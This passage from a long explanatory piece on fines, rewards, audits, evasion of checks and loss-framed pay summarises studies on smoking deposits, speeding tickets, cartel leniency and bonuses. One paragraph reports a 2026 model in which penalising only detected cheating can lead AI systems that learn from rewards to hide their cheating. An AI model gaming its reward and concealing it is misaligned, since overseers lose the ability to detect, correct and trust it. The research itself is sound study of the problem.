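Rewards worked better than deposits overall, and saliva tests confirmed who had stopped smoking. Deposits look three times as effective in the last row, but smokers willing to risk $150 of their own money were probably more likely to quit anyway.

Comparing whole groups avoids this problem because chance decided who received which offer. Deposits raised the success rate by 4.2 percentage points compared with the usual help. Since only 13.7 per cent of people offered deposits took part, those who did must have gained about 31 points on average. Rewards raised the rate by 9.7 points, and 90 per cent of people offered them took part, so their average gain was about 11 points.

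These two figures still describe different people. Halpern and colleagues estimated that among smokers who would accept either offer, the deposit produced a success rate 13.2 percentage points higher than the reward, with a margin of error from 3.1 to 22.8. The estimate depends on how much more likely these smokers were to stop in the first place than smokers who would accept only a reward. Halpern and colleagues put their odds of stopping at about nine times as high. If the odds were 23 times as high, the upper end of the plausible range, the deposit's advantage would fall to 6.4 points and could be zero.

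If the deposit had the same effect on everyone who accepted it, just under a third of smokers would have to accept it for it to do as much good as the reward. The true figure is probably higher, because people who need more persuading to sign up would probably also be less likely to quit. Halpern and colleagues suggest testing deposits smaller than $150. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein, quoted in The Pharmaceutical Journal, favours deposits in principle but thinks rewards are a much better bet unless more people can be persuaded to enrol.

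About half of those who had stopped smoking at six months could not show that they were still abstinent at twelve, and by then only the reward groups were doing better than the group that got the usual help. But the deposit scheme cost less per person who stopped, so an employer that cares mainly about its budget might prefer it, although it helps fewer people.

The trial doesn't show how many smokers couldn't find $150 and how many had the money but wouldn't risk it. A smaller deposit, or one paid in instalments, would help the first group but might not persuade the second. A dislike of losses may explain both why so few smokers accepted the deposit and why it worked well for those who did.

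### Fines that people don't pay

Drivers can't opt out of being fined for speeding, but they can refuse to pay. Traxler and Dušek (2023), in *Fines, Non-Payment, and Revenues*, studied about 229,000 speed camera tickets from Říčany, the Czech town where they had also measured how tickets change driving. The car's owner has 15 days to pay, after which the town starts a formal process and can add a late fee of up to $230.

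Owners paid about 76 per cent of the tickets in full within the 15 days, and 87 per cent within a year. The fine rises in steps with speed. Traxler and Dušek compared drivers on either side of each step and estimated that a 10 per cent higher fine reduced the share paid on time by about 1.2 percentage points. The largest step, at 20 km/h over the limit, raised the average fine by about 80 per cent and reduced the share paid on time by 3.6 points. Nearly everyone paid either the whole fine or nothing. Drivers caught at higher speeds were also less likely to pay on time.

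Even with non-payment on this scale, higher fines brought in more money. Each extra dollar of fine brought in about 60 cents within 15 days, and a 10 per cent rise in the fine increased the money collected by almost 9 per cent. Most of the people who didn't pay could probably have afforded to, since the fines were between about $30 and $90, the population was fairly well off, and companies received 45 per cent of the tickets. Non-payment here has more to do with people's willingness to ignore a letter than with poverty.

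American court fines fall on poorer people, and courts collect a much smaller share of them. Traxler and Dušek cite a randomised trial by Pager and colleagues in which only 20 per cent of the people who still owed criminal fines and fees paid anything, and 5 per cent paid in full. Menendez and colleagues found that the counties they studied collected between 36 and 61 per cent of such debts, and spent about 41 cents on hearings and jail for every dollar collected. Giles found that adding $300, or 47 per cent, to court charges in Milwaukee reduced the share of people who cleared their debt within three and a half years by 9 percentage points.

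A city that collected only 36 per cent of its restaurant fines would need a fine of almost 1,400 to have the same average effect as a fine of 500 that everyone paid. The higher fine would lead more owners not to pay, so the city would have to raise it further. If the same owners fail to pay every time, the average is misleading, because the higher fine would fall on owners whom the old one already deterred. Those who never pay would have no more reason to clean unless the city could take something else from them, such as their licence.

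## Checks that make mistakes or can be evaded

Real inspectors sometimes fail clean kitchens and pass dirty ones, which the restaurant example left out, and owners who expect a visit can try to fool them. Either problem raises the fine a city needs to deter violations, and sometimes no fine is large enough.

### Fining the innocent

Let f be the false-flag rate, the chance that in a given month the city wrongly marks an owner who has cleaned as having a dirty kitchen. As before, p is the chance that it catches a kitchen that really is dirty. The city gives every owner R, and takes it back, along with F, from anyone it flags. On average the two choices now bring in:

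- cleaning: R − f(F + R)
- not cleaning: G + R − p(F + R)

Cleaning does at least as well when

**(p − f)(F + R) ≥ G**

With p at 0.2 and f at 0.05, the fine and reward must total 100/0.15, or about 667, instead of the 500 that would be enough if checks made no false accusations. If the city uses only a fine, an owner who cleans every month still pays an average of 33 a month in mistaken fines.

| False-flag rate | Fine needed, with no reward | Average monthly loss to mistaken fines for an owner who cleans |
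|---|---|---|
| 0 | 500 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 667 | 33 |
| 0.10 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 0.15 | 2,000 | 300 |
| 0.19 | 10,000 | 1,900 |
| 0.20 | no fine works | – |

When a clean kitchen is as likely to be fined as a dirty one (f = p), cleaning doesn't change how much the owner expects to pay in fines. If a clean kitchen were more likely to be fined (f > p), a larger fine would give owners a stronger reason not to clean.

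The city can make up the average loss from mistaken fines by splitting the 667 into a fine of 633 and a reward of 33. Owners who clean then break even over time, but in any one month a few of them are still fined 633 by mistake.

Passing a dirty kitchen weakens deterrence as much as condemning a clean one. Polinsky and Shavell show that the incentive depends on the chance of a check multiplied by one minus the sum of the two error rates. Suppose the inspector visits in one month out of four, passes 20 per cent of dirty kitchens and condemns 20 per cent of clean ones. Then p is 0.2 and f is 0.05, as above, and the difference is 0.25 × (1 − 0.2 − 0.2) = 0.15. If the city demands stronger evidence before it fines anyone, the inspector will condemn fewer clean kitchens but pass more dirty ones. This strengthens deterrence only if the share of clean kitchens condemned falls by more than the share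 of dirty kitchens passed rises.

More frequent visits by the same inspector don't reduce the average loss for owners who clean. If the visits double, p − f doubles to 0.3 and the fine can fall to 333, but mistaken fines come twice as often, so the average loss is still 33. If instead the inspector is more accurate and each error rate falls to 10 per cent, with one visit in four, a fine of 500 is enough and the average loss falls to 12.5.

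Mistakes also strengthen the case against very heavy fines when people dislike risk, because those who obey the rule may be fined too. Polinsky and Shavell point out that these people often far outnumber the offenders, so sparing them this risk can make the best fine much lower. People may also protect themselves by doing more than the rule requires. If the rule sets a standard of cleanliness and the inspector measures it imprecisely, owners have a reason to clean well beyond the standard.

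Heavy fines with rare checks produce fewer false accusations, but each one does more damage. *Strategic Classification Has a Missing Lever* (Ebrahimi and Franceschetti, 2026) compares the choice a private firm would make with the choice that is best for everyone. The firm might be a lender that scores applicants partly on claims that are easy to fake, such as how much they own. A check catches a faker with probability p and wrongly flags an honest applicant with a smaller probability, αp. Anyone flagged loses Δ, which includes the lost loan and any added penalty. Applicants stop faking when pΔ reaches D, the gain from faking.

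The firm pays for its checks and counts each honest applicant it turns away as a wrong decision. Checking less reduces both its spending and these errors, so it chooses the heaviest penalty the law allows and the fewest checks. A planner who also counts the harm to falsely accused people, and thinks this harm grows faster than the penalty, sets the penalty below that maximum.

Suppose half of all applicants are honest, α is 0.1, D is 0.8, and the law caps Δ at 8. A check costs a twentieth as much as a wrong decision, and a false accusation does as much harm as Δ²/2 wrong decisions.

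| | Firm's choice | Planner's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Loss when flagged, Δ | 8 | 2 |
| Chance of catching a faker, p | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| Honest people flagged, per 1,000 applicants | 5 | 20 |
| Harm to each of them | 32 | 2 |
| Total harm to them | 160 | 40 |

The firm accuses a quarter as many honest people as the planner does, but does them four times as much harm in total. In this model the planner's best penalty doesn't depend on D, so if faking becomes more tempting, the planner should check more often and keep the penalty the same. The conclusion assumes that nobody compensates the falsely accused. Ebrahimi and Franceschetti also show that there can be too many checks. Once all the fakers have given up, further checks only flag honest applicants, and eventually honest people stop applying.

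In some settings, such as peer review, nobody can check a report against the facts. A designer can instead pay people who agree with the majority and charge those who don't. *A Tunable Incentive Mechanism for Binary Aggregation Without Verification* (Chen and Golab, 2026) studies one such scheme, in which some people look at the evidence and others just give the answer that seemed more likely beforehand. The reward must be large enough relative to the penalty for people who look to take part. But if they win the reward less often than people who don't look, a larger reward makes not looking more attractive. With eleven people, five of whom don't look and six of whom look but judge wrongly 45 per cent of the time, no ratio of reward to penalty both gets people who look to take part and makes looking more attractive than not looking. A different scheme might do better.

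### Refunds for people who told the truth

Checks cost money even when they never make mistakes, so a designer wants only as many as it takes to keep people honest. *Samurai Accountant* (Border and Sobel, 1987) studies this problem for a collector, such as a tax office or a manager whose divisions report their own profits, who can't see how much money people have. In this model, the collector can't take more than a person has, and an audit always reveals the truth. The best schemes audit at random, audit low reports more often than high ones, and give money back to people whose audits show they told the truth.

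Suppose some people earn 100 and owe 20 in tax, while others earn 200 and owe 80. A high earner who reports 100 saves 60 unless the tax office audits the report, in which case it takes all 200. If the office audits a third of low reports, a high earner who lies pays 20 two times out of three and 200 otherwise. That averages 80, the same as an honest high earner pays. Auditing every low report would also keep people honest, but it would cost three times as much.

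The tax office needs fewer audits if it charges low earners more in advance and refunds those it audits and finds honest.

| Low earner pays in advance | Honest low earner's final position after an audit | Share of low reports the office must audit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | has paid 20 | 33% |
| 28.57 | has paid nothing | 30% |
| 50 | has received 100 | 20% |
| 66.67 | has received 400 | 10% |

In every row, an honest low earner pays 20 on average, and a high earner who lies pays 80. Honest people and liars both make the larger advance payment, but only honest people can get it back. The refund therefore makes lying more expensive without costing honest people anything extra on average.

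The office could continue down the table until it offers an enormous prize and audits almost nobody. This is the reward version of Becker's rare but very large fine, and Border and Sobel rule it out because at some point nobody would believe the promise. They assume that the collector can refund at most what the person paid. Under the best scheme, for each report, the collector either takes everything the person claims to have, refunds the whole payment if an audit finds the report honest, or never audits.

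In one example, half the people have 100, a quarter have 200 and a quarter have 300. An audit costs 100, and the collector wants as much money as possible. Amounts here are multiplied by 100.

| Report | Payment in advance | Chance of an audit | Payment after an honest audit | Kept on average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 60% | 100 | 0 |
| 200 | 200 | 20% | 0 | 40 |
| 300 | 220 | none | – | 80 |

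After paying for the audits, the collector ends up with 110 per person, a tenth more than the 100 it could take from everyone without any audits. The poorest people lose everything, which Border and Sobel call an unpleasant consequence and show to be true whenever the best scheme includes any audits. This happens because their collector cares only about total revenue and the number of audits. A government that first decides what each group should pay, as in the earlier example, can use refunds without ruining anyone.

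Border and Sobel assume that people care only about average outcomes. If people dislike risk, honest people should still be glad of an audit, but the refunds should be less extreme because uncertainty itself makes such people worse off. Border and Sobel refer readers to Mookherjee and Png for a more detailed analysis of risk-averse taxpayers.

The promise is hard to keep. Since the scheme makes everyone tell the truth, the tax office knows before each audit that it will find nothing, pay for the audit and then hand back the tax. Dari-Mattiacci and De Geest saw the same temptation to skip the check in any reward that depends on one. If people don't believe that the tax office will return anything, its best policy is to audit every report below some level and none above it, rather than choosing at random. Border and Sobel suggest handing the audits to officials whose own incentives favour carrying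 them out.

### When a larger fine leads to more hiding

Suppose an owner can hide a dirty kitchen at a cost of c, which lowers the chance of getting caught from p to p′. An owner who has decided not to clean will hide the dirt when the expected penalty this avoids is greater than the cost:

**(p − p′)(F + R) > c**

A larger fine makes hiding more attractive. So does a larger reward that the city withholds from those it catches, because hiding protects the reward too. Suppose the city pays no reward, and hiding costs 30 and lowers the chance of getting caught from 0.2 to 0.05. For a violator who minimizes expected costs, hiding is then worthwhile if the fine is above 200.

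| Fine | Owner's gain from a dirty kitchen | Owner's gain from a hidden dirty kitchen | What the owner does |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 80 | 65 | leaves it dirty |
| 300 | 40 | 55 | leaves it dirty and hides it |
| 500 | 0 | 45 | leaves it dirty and hides it |
| 1,000 | −100 | 20 | leaves it dirty and hides it |
| 1,500 | −200 | −5 | cleans |

A fine of 500 would be enough if owners couldn't hide dirt, but because they can, it must be above 1,400. The city could also wrongly conclude from its own figures that a smaller increase had worked. If it has 1,000 such owners and raises the fine from 100 to 300, its inspector finds 50 dirty kitchens a month instead of 200, although no kitchen is any cleaner.

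In this example a larger fine never makes an owner more likely to leave the kitchen dirty. But *Deterrence and avoidance* (Nussim and Tabbach, 2009) shows that when offenders can spend money to avoid punishment, heavier punishment or stricter enforcement may increase crime. This can happen, for example, when the same spending protects many offences. Suppose one owner has ten restaurants, and cleaning costs 10 a month in the smallest, 20 in the next and so on up to 100. For 300 a month, the owner can hire a manager to hide the dirt in all of them, which again lowers the chance of getting caught from 0.2 to 0.05.

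With a fine of 250, the manager isn't worth hiring. A dirty kitchen costs the owner 50 in fines on average, so the owner leaves the five that cost more than 50 to clean. With a fine of 500, the owner would clean every kitchen if there were no manager, but hiring one cuts the expected fine to 25 per dirty kitchen. The owner therefore hires the manager and leaves eight kitchens dirty, three more than at a fine of 250. At 600, the manager is no longer worth hiring, and the owner cleans all ten.

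The manager's salary is also a loss to society, because hiding dirt produces nothing of value. Malik (1990), in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement*, therefore concluded that the highest possible fine, which is best in Becker's model, isn't always best. Later papers differ on how often this matters. Langlais, in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, finds that the maximum fine is still best if offenders' efforts to escape punishment respond more to how often the state punishes than to how severely. Tabbach, in *The Social Desirability of Punishment Avoidance*, argues that hiding can even be useful when the punishment is prison, because it burdens the offender, which deters to some extent, and may be a smaller loss to society than a prison term.

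An owner may also bribe the inspector. Polinsky and Shavell note that this weakens deterrence because the bribe is smaller than the fine. An owner who faces a fine of 500 will pay any smaller sum to avoid it, so a higher fine lets a dishonest inspector charge more. The inspector could also demand money from the owner of a clean kitchen by threatening a false report, and a higher fine makes that threat more frightening.

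The law can also punish people for hiding an offence. After the scandals at Enron and other American companies, Congress ordered a review of the penalties for obstructing justice, and in 2003 the US Sentencing Commission in effect doubled the sentence for serious cases. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, argues that such penalties work less well than they seem to. They discourage some people from covering up, but give those who still do it a reason to hide the cover-up too. If the law punishes that as well, they have a reason to hide the second cover-up, and so on. To discourage hiding at every step, a court would have to punish each cover-up more heavily than the one before, and it could hardly tell them apart. Sanchirico finds that American sentencing guidelines instead point towards lighter sentences for the later steps.

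He would keep these penalties but rely more on making it less useful to spend effort on hiding. For example, if investigators question witnesses without letting them consult notes, a witness gains less from spending hours preparing a detailed false story. If prosecutors offer deals to people who cooperate, employees whose boss orders them to destroy documents have a reason to keep copies in secret. A measure that only makes hiding more difficult may fail, because people may respond by trying harder. In the restaurant example, training the inspector to find hidden dirt would work. If an owner who hides dirt were then caught with probability 0.14 instead of 0.05, a fine of 500 would be just enough again.

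Another approach is to subsidize legal alternatives, which Nussim and Tabbach find reduces both crime and hiding. If the city paid 45 of each cleaning bill of 100, an owner who hid the dirt would save only 55. Hiding costs 30, and the remaining risk of a 500 fine costs 25 on average, so the owner would gain nothing by hiding it. The city would need to pay the cleaning company directly, because otherwise owners could claim the money and still hide the dirt.

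Hochberg (2026), in *Fixed or just hidden?*, applies the same comparison to AI systems that learn from rewards. In his mathematical model, a training penalty that falls only on detected cheating can favour concealed cheating. This happens when concealment lowers the system's reward by less than the penalty would, and still leaves it with more reward than honest work. Removing the reward for cheating, or rewarding the system for honestly reporting that it can't do a task, need not have this effect.

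### Paying people to report

An offender who confesses has no reason to hide, and Polinsky and Shavell show that the law can encourage confessions with almost no loss of deterrence. Suppose the fine is $1,000 and the authorities catch one offender in ten, so an offender expects to pay $100 on average. If those who report themselves pay $99, offenders who care only about the average payment will all confess, and breaking the rule is only $1 cheaper than before. The authorities no longer have to find the offender or prove the case, and offenders face a certain small payment instead of a small chance of a large one. Early confession may also limit the harm, for example when a firm reports a toxic leak before it spreads.

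Confessions don't always reduce the work of enforcement. An officer who watches a road for speeding drivers has to stay there even if some of them confess. The discount for confessing must also be larger where offenders can hide violations. With a fine of 500, an owner who hides a dirty kitchen loses an average of 55 a month, 30 for hiding it and 25 in fines, and so won't confess if confessing costs more than that.

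Confession matters more when several people break the law together, because each of them can report the others. A cartel is a group of firms that secretly agree to keep prices high. Most rich countries now find cartels mainly through leniency programmes, which reduce or cancel the penalty for a member that reports the others. These programmes have led to many more convictions, but that doesn't show there are fewer cartels, since nobody can count those that remain hidden. Economists have therefore used indirect methods. One study found that cartels probably became rarer after the United States reformed its programme in 1993, and another found no clear effect from the programme the European Union introduced in 1996.

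In a laboratory, researchers can count every cartel. Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues (2008), in *Fines, Leniency and Rewards in Antitrust*, had 390 people in Stockholm and Rome play the part of competing firms, in pairs. In each round, both players chose a price from 0 to 12. If both acted as ordinary competitors they would charge 3 and earn 100 points each. If both charged 9 they would earn 180 each, but a player who then cut the price to 7 would earn 296 and leave the other with 20. Players could discuss prices beforehand if both wanted to, and any pair that did so counted as a cartel until it was caught. The experiment compared four sets of rules:

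- No law against cartels.
- A fine of 200 for each member, with a 10 per cent chance of detection in each round. Members could report the cartel, but the one who reported paid the fine too.
- The same fine with leniency. A player who reported alone paid nothing, and if both reported, each paid half.
- The same fine with a reward. A player who reported alone also received the 200 that the other player paid.

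| | No law | Fine | Fine and leniency | Fine and reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs in a cartel, average over all rounds | 96% | 58% | 26% | 23% |
| Cartels that a member reported, per round | – | 9% | 51% | 94% |
| Average price, all pairs | 4.9 | 5.3 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Average price inside cartels | 5.0 | 6.1 | 7.0 | 5.3 |

The fine alone made cartels much rarer, but the overall average price rose, leaving customers slightly worse off than with no law at all. The evidence for the price rise is weaker than the evidence for the fall in cartels.

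The main reason appears to be that the fine gave cartel members a way to punish each other. When one player undercut the agreed price, the other reported the cartel 29 per cent of the time, even though reporting cost them 200 as well. Players who feared this kept to the agreement more often. To test this explanation, Bigoni and colleagues ran a version with the same fine but no way to report. In Rome, where they could make the comparison, the average cartel price was 3.6 without reporting and 5.0 with it. In another version, players met a new partner in every round, so they could not gain later from punishing a cheat. They still reported about a third of the time when only the partner had cheated, so the motive was more likely anger than strategy.

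Leniency cut the number of cartels by more than half compared with the fine alone, and prices fell back to about where they were with no law. A player who undercut the price usually reported the cartel in the same round, before the partner could see what had happened. This destroyed trust. With the fine alone, close to 40 per cent of convicted pairs formed a new cartel immediately, while under leniency pairs almost never did so after one member had cheated and reported the other. The few cartels that survived were more stable, probably because members knew how long the price war after a betrayal would last. (The average of 7.0 exaggerates this, because a cartel ended as soon as someone reported it, so the price wars that followed don't count.)

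Rewards brought prices closest to the competitive level, but they also gave some players a reason to propose a cartel in order to report it. Players tried to start price talks 48 per cent of the time under the reward, compared with 38 per cent under leniency. This did little damage in the experiment, but a real authority would be paying people who had set up the offence. Players could also report a cartel only when one existed, whereas a real scheme would attract some false reports and need checks accurate enough to reject them. Despite these risks, South Korea and the United Kingdom have introduced rewards for people who report cartels, after the United States had used rewards successfully against tax evasion and fraud on the government.

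*Trust, Leniency and Deterrence* (Bigoni, Fridolfsson and colleagues, 2014), which reports a later experiment by the same team, found that a high fine strongly deterred cartels when the first member to report received immunity. This held even when the authority had no chance of finding a cartel by itself, because each member feared that another would report. Without leniency, the chance of detection and the expected fine mattered more. The probability of being caught, p in the basic condition, can therefore depend on other offenders as well as inspectors. An owner who hides a dirty kitchen has no cartel partners, but the cooks know about it and could report it.

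## The same money as a bonus or as a loss

Under the basic condition, a fine and a reward of the same size are equal incentives, regardless of how a breach is discovered. Many psychologists and economists expect the fine to work better because of loss aversion, the tendency in Kahneman and Tversky's prospect theory to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains.

In the simplest version, people count gains and losses from what they already have. A gain of x counts as x, and a loss of x counts as λx, where λ is the loss weight and is greater than 1. If keeping a rule takes effort that the person would give up c to avoid, then

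- a bonus of x for keeping it is enough when **x ≥ c**
- a fine of x for breaking it is enough when **λx ≥ c**

Laboratory experiments typically put λ, the weight people give a loss relative to an equal gain, at just over 2. Suppose it is 2, and a worker would give up 150 to avoid staying late. A promise of 100 for staying won't persuade this worker, but a threat to take away 100 will, because the loss counts as 200.

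The employer may not need a fine to get this effect. It can pay the 100 in advance and take it back if the worker leaves early. The pay is the same as with an ordinary bonus, but the worker comes to think of the 100 as already earned and works harder to keep it. Economists call this loss framing.

Fines can also have a stronger effect than bonuses because an extra dollar matters less to people as they get richer, but that can't explain different reactions to very small fines and bonuses, such as the five-cent incentive Homonoff (2018) studied in *Can Small Incentives Have Large Effects?* She cites the economist Matthew Rabin's calculation that the value of a dollar should hardly change when wealth changes by less than $1,000.

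### Five cents for a shopping bag

On 1 January 2012, Montgomery County, Maryland, next to Washington, DC, began taxing disposable shopping bags five cents each. Some supermarkets in the area already paid customers five cents for each reusable bag they brought. Homonoff's researchers stood at the exits of 16 supermarkets before and after the tax began and recorded the bags of 16,251 customers.

The share of Montgomery County customers who took a disposable bag fell from 82 to 40 per cent. It hardly changed in Washington, which had taxed bags since 2010, or in Arlington, Virginia, which had no tax. Homonoff estimates that the tax cut the share by 42 percentage points. The bonus seems to have done almost nothing, as a comparison of stores with different policies shows. (It leaves out an organic chain whose customers may care more about the environment.)

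| Store's policy | Customers taking a disposable bag | Customers using a reusable bag |
|---|---|---|
| No incentive | 84.3% | 13.1% |
| Bonus only | 81.9% | 15.4% |
| Tax only | 40.8% | 44.2% |
| Tax and bonus | 40.4% | 47.8% |

The evidence on the bonus is weaker than the evidence on the tax because the stores had introduced the bonus before the study began. Homonoff could only compare different stores, whose customers may differ. But even if nobody in the bonus-only stores would have brought a reusable bag without the bonus, it raised reusable bag use by at most 15 percentage points, compared with 33 for the tax.

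The tax and the bonus differed in more than the direction of the payment. The press covered the tax widely, and 98 per cent of customers knew about it, but only 52 per cent of customers in stores with a bonus knew about the bonus. Even when Homonoff counts only the people who knew, the bonus raised reusable bag use by only about 6 points. The tax was a law, so shoppers may have taken it as a sign that disposable bags were wrong, whereas the bonus was a store's own policy. A survey of shoppers' attitudes found no clear change after the tax began, but its estimates were too imprecise to rule one out. Unlike the bonus, the tax rewarded people who carried their shopping without a bag. It also ended free bags, and people may value getting something free for its own sake.

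If loss aversion explained the whole remaining difference, the loss weight would be about 5.3, more than twice the usual laboratory figure. A store would have to pay a bonus of about 25 cents to match the five-cent tax. Homonoff concludes that loss aversion may be unusually strong here or that something else contributed. The second explanation seems more likely because so many other things differed.

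Her survey offers a cleaner comparison, though only of what people said. She asked customers whether a five-cent incentive would influence their decision to bring a bag, randomly describing the incentive as either a bonus or a tax. About 19 per cent answered "definitely" for the bonus and 48 per cent for the tax.

In one chain's Washington stores, the share of customers taking a disposable bag fell from 58 to 42 per cent during the first month of the tax and stayed near that level for two and a half years. If shoppers had come to expect the charge and stopped feeling it as a loss, the share should have risen again, unless bringing a bag had become a habit by then.

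### The same pay in two forms

An employer can test the effect of framing more cleanly than a county can, by offering exactly the same pay with either a bonus or a penalty. A review from IZA World of Labor describes an early experiment in which 68 MBA students played employees and chose how hard to work. Harder work cost them money but made their firm more likely to reach its production target. One group had a salary of $20 plus a $10 bonus if the firm reached the target, and the other had a salary of $30 minus a $10 penalty if it didn't. Both groups were therefore paid $30 after success and $20 after failure, but students facing the bonus chose 57 per cent of the maximum effort on average, while those facing the penalty chose 74 per cent.

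The students only picked a number, but the economists Tanjim Hossain and John List tested the idea on people doing their ordinary jobs in a Chinese electronics factory. For four weeks, the company promised some workers 80 yuan for every week they met a target. It told others that it had provisionally awarded them 320 yuan and would deduct 80 for every week they missed the target. Output was about 1 per cent higher in the second group, and the difference appeared only among assembly-line workers, not among inspectors. The gain was small, but the company only had to change the wording of a letter to get it.

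Teachers in Chicago Heights, Illinois, had much more money at stake. Fryer, Levitt and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Framing*, tested bonuses in nine schools over two school years. Some teachers received a bonus at the end of the year, based on how much their pupils' test scores improved compared with those of similar pupils elsewhere. Others received $4,000 in the autumn, about 8 per cent of an average salary, and had to return some or all of it if their pupils didn't do well enough.

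In the first year, the prepaid bonus raised maths scores by 0.23 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores are spread), enough to move an average pupil from the 50th to about the 59th percentile. The ordinary bonus raised them by 0.10, too little to distinguish from chance. In the second year, neither had any effect. Over both years, the prepaid bonus raised scores by 0.12 and the ordinary one by 0.05, a gap that is small compared with the uncertainty in each estimate.

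The study became well known before the second year's results reduced the estimated effect. The first report, *Enhancing the Efficacy of Teacher Incentives through Loss Aversion* (2012), put the gain from prepaid bonuses between 0.20 and 0.40 standard deviations. Fryer and colleagues suggest that the bonuses may have failed in the second year partly because teachers and pupils had moved between the groups, but they accept that the first year's effect may not repeat.

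### Tests that found little difference

In *Bonus versus Penalty* (2016), De Quidt, Fallucchi and colleagues suggested that earlier experiments might disagree because workers knew the target in some but not in others. A worker who knows the target can stop on reaching it, while one who doesn't must keep worrying about the loss. They recruited 853 Americans online to turn words into number codes for ten minutes. Half the contracts offered $0.50 plus a $1.50 bonus for reaching a target, and half offered $2.00 minus a $1.50 penalty for missing it. Some workers knew the target was 45 words, while others knew only that it depended on the average in an earlier study.

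| | Bonus | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Target announced | 39 words | 38 words |
| Target not announced | 40 words | 41 words |

Neither difference is distinguishable from chance. The group with the hidden target was large enough to have a 98 per cent chance of detecting an effect as big as those reported in earlier experiments with uncertain targets. De Quidt and colleagues also measured each worker's loss aversion by asking which gambles they would accept. Under the penalty with a hidden target, more loss-averse workers did better, as the theory predicts. The frame may therefore affect only some people. The effect may also have been weak because the workers never held the $2.00 they stood to lose.

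A meta-analysis that pooled 26 experiments found that people produced more under loss-framed pay in 21 of them. The average gain was 0.33 standard deviations in laboratory experiments (margin of error 0.11 to 0.56) and 0.02 in field experiments (margin of error −0.03 to 0.07).

The smaller experiments, mostly in laboratories, found larger effects. This could be because researchers and journals tend to publish small studies only when the results are striking, and a small study of a weak effect gets a striking result only by luck. Correcting for this reduces the laboratory average to 0.02, the same as in the field. The correction assumes that small studies wouldn't otherwise find larger effects, so it is too large if laboratory tasks really do suit loss framing better.

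The same research team then ran a laboratory experiment with 268 students at Georgia State University, more than twice the size of the typical laboratory study. Students counted the ones in grids of zeros and ones for four minutes at a time. They earned 25 cents per grid under one contract, while under the loss contract they received $25 in cash first and gave back 25 cents for every grid short of 100. They solved 30.2 grids on average under the loss contract and 29.3 under the other, a gain of 3 per cent or 0.12 standard deviations. This effect was about a third as large as the average in laboratory studies.

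### Car dealers who sold less

Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank (2025), in *The Negative Consequences of Loss-Framed Performance Incentives*, report a trial in which a car manufacturer put far larger sums at stake. Its managers had read about loss framing and planned to pay all their dealers' sales bonuses in advance, but the researchers they consulted persuaded them to run the trial first.

The manufacturer set every dealer a monthly sales target for each of two groups of models. A dealer that sold 110 per cent of a target earned an extra $700 or $800 on every car it had sold in that group that month. For an average dealer, the car that brought its sales to 110 per cent of the target was worth $22,300 in one group and $12,000 in the other.

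From May 2017, 140 dealers received the bonuses at the start of each month, an average of $37,395, and paid back whatever they hadn't earned. Another 154 went on receiving their bonuses afterwards. Chance decided which, except that the manufacturer had a few areas swapped so that neighbouring competitors would be treated alike. Over four months, the prepaid dealers sold 2.3 fewer cars a month than they would otherwise have done, a fall of 3.8 per cent. (An early draft by Pierce, Rees-Jones and Blank put it at 5 per cent.)

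The estimate is imprecise. If prepaying made no difference, chance would produce a gap this large about one time in twelve. But the data make a gain of more than a third of a car a month unlikely. Prepayment is also an interest-free loan to the dealers, so a manufacturer that gets no extra sales from it loses money.

Sales of the models with the smaller bonus fell by about 15 per cent, and this result is much less likely to be chance. Sales of the models with the larger bonus hardly changed on average, but fewer dealers ended the month just below the target for that bonus. Some sold enough extra cars to pass it, while others ended far below it.

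Pierce and colleagues think the dealers became so anxious to keep the larger bonus that they neglected the other cars. To test this, they looked at months when a dealer sold less than half of what it needed for the larger bonus and had presumably given up on it. In those months, prepaying seems to have helped sales of the other cars. This supports their explanation, but only about one month in nine was like this, and which months those were depended on the dealers' own behavior.

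They also show how loss framing can reduce sales even when a seller behaves as the theory predicts. Suppose a seller earns 1 per sale and has a target of 10 sales for each of two products. With a loss weight of 3, each sale above target counts as 1 and each sale short of it counts as −3.

| Seller's plan | Product A | Product B | Total sales | Value compared with the targets, loss weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
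| Meet both targets | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| Favour product B | 9 | 12 | 21 | 2 − 3 = −1 |

Under an ordinary bonus the seller favours product B and sells 21. Under the loss frame the seller meets both targets and sells 20.

The same thing can happen with one product if a seller can choose how much risk to take. A safe approach sells exactly 10. A bolder one is equally likely to sell any number from 7 to 14, or 10.5 on average. Against a target of 10, the bolder approach has an average gain of 1.25 and an average loss of 0.75. With a loss weight of 3, its value to the seller is 1.25 − 2.25 = −1, so the seller chooses the safe approach and sells less on average.

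Pierce and colleagues prove that loss framing makes a plan more attractive if and only if the plan reduces the expected loss. When people can reduce that loss only by producing more, loss framing can't reduce output. Counting digits in a laboratory is close to this case, but selling cars and teaching are not, because a dealer can move effort between models and a teacher can concentrate on whatever the test measures.

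### Why the results disagree

Publication bias seems to explain most of the gap between laboratory and field results, since the larger laboratory tests also found small effects or none. It can't explain why the dealers did worse under loss framing. The most convincing explanation for that is their freedom to shift effort. Whether workers can see the target seems to matter little, judging by de Quidt and colleagues' experiment.

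How long the incentive lasts may matter more. Most laboratory sessions lasted less than two hours, and the factory trial lasted only four weeks. The teachers worked under their contracts for two school years, and the effect had gone by the second. The bag tax kept working for years, but shoppers paid it again on every visit. Nobody has shown that workers still think of a prepaid bonus as their own after having to return a few.

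Loss framing also affects only some workers. After trying both contracts, the Georgia State students could choose one for a final round. Two-thirds chose the ordinary contract, 22 per cent chose the loss contract and the rest had no preference. The loss contract raised output by about 3.5 grids among those who chose it and by almost nothing among the others. Those who chose it had been slower than the rest under the ordinary contract, and the loss contract only brought them up to the others' level. An employer that offered only loss contracts would therefore risk losing workers who prefer ordinary ones, without attracting better workers.

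Other evidence on workers' preferences points the other way. In an experiment that IZA World of Labor describes, online workers were 25 per cent more likely to accept a job with a penalty than the same job with a bonus. But each worker saw only one contract, and the penalty version quoted higher basic pay. About 90 per cent of the Chicago Heights teachers agreed to take part, though only 24 per cent of the car dealers did, and many of the dealers who declined wanted to avoid the extra accounting. The teachers and dealers stood to lose the employer's money, whereas the smokers were asked to risk $150 of their own, and most refused.

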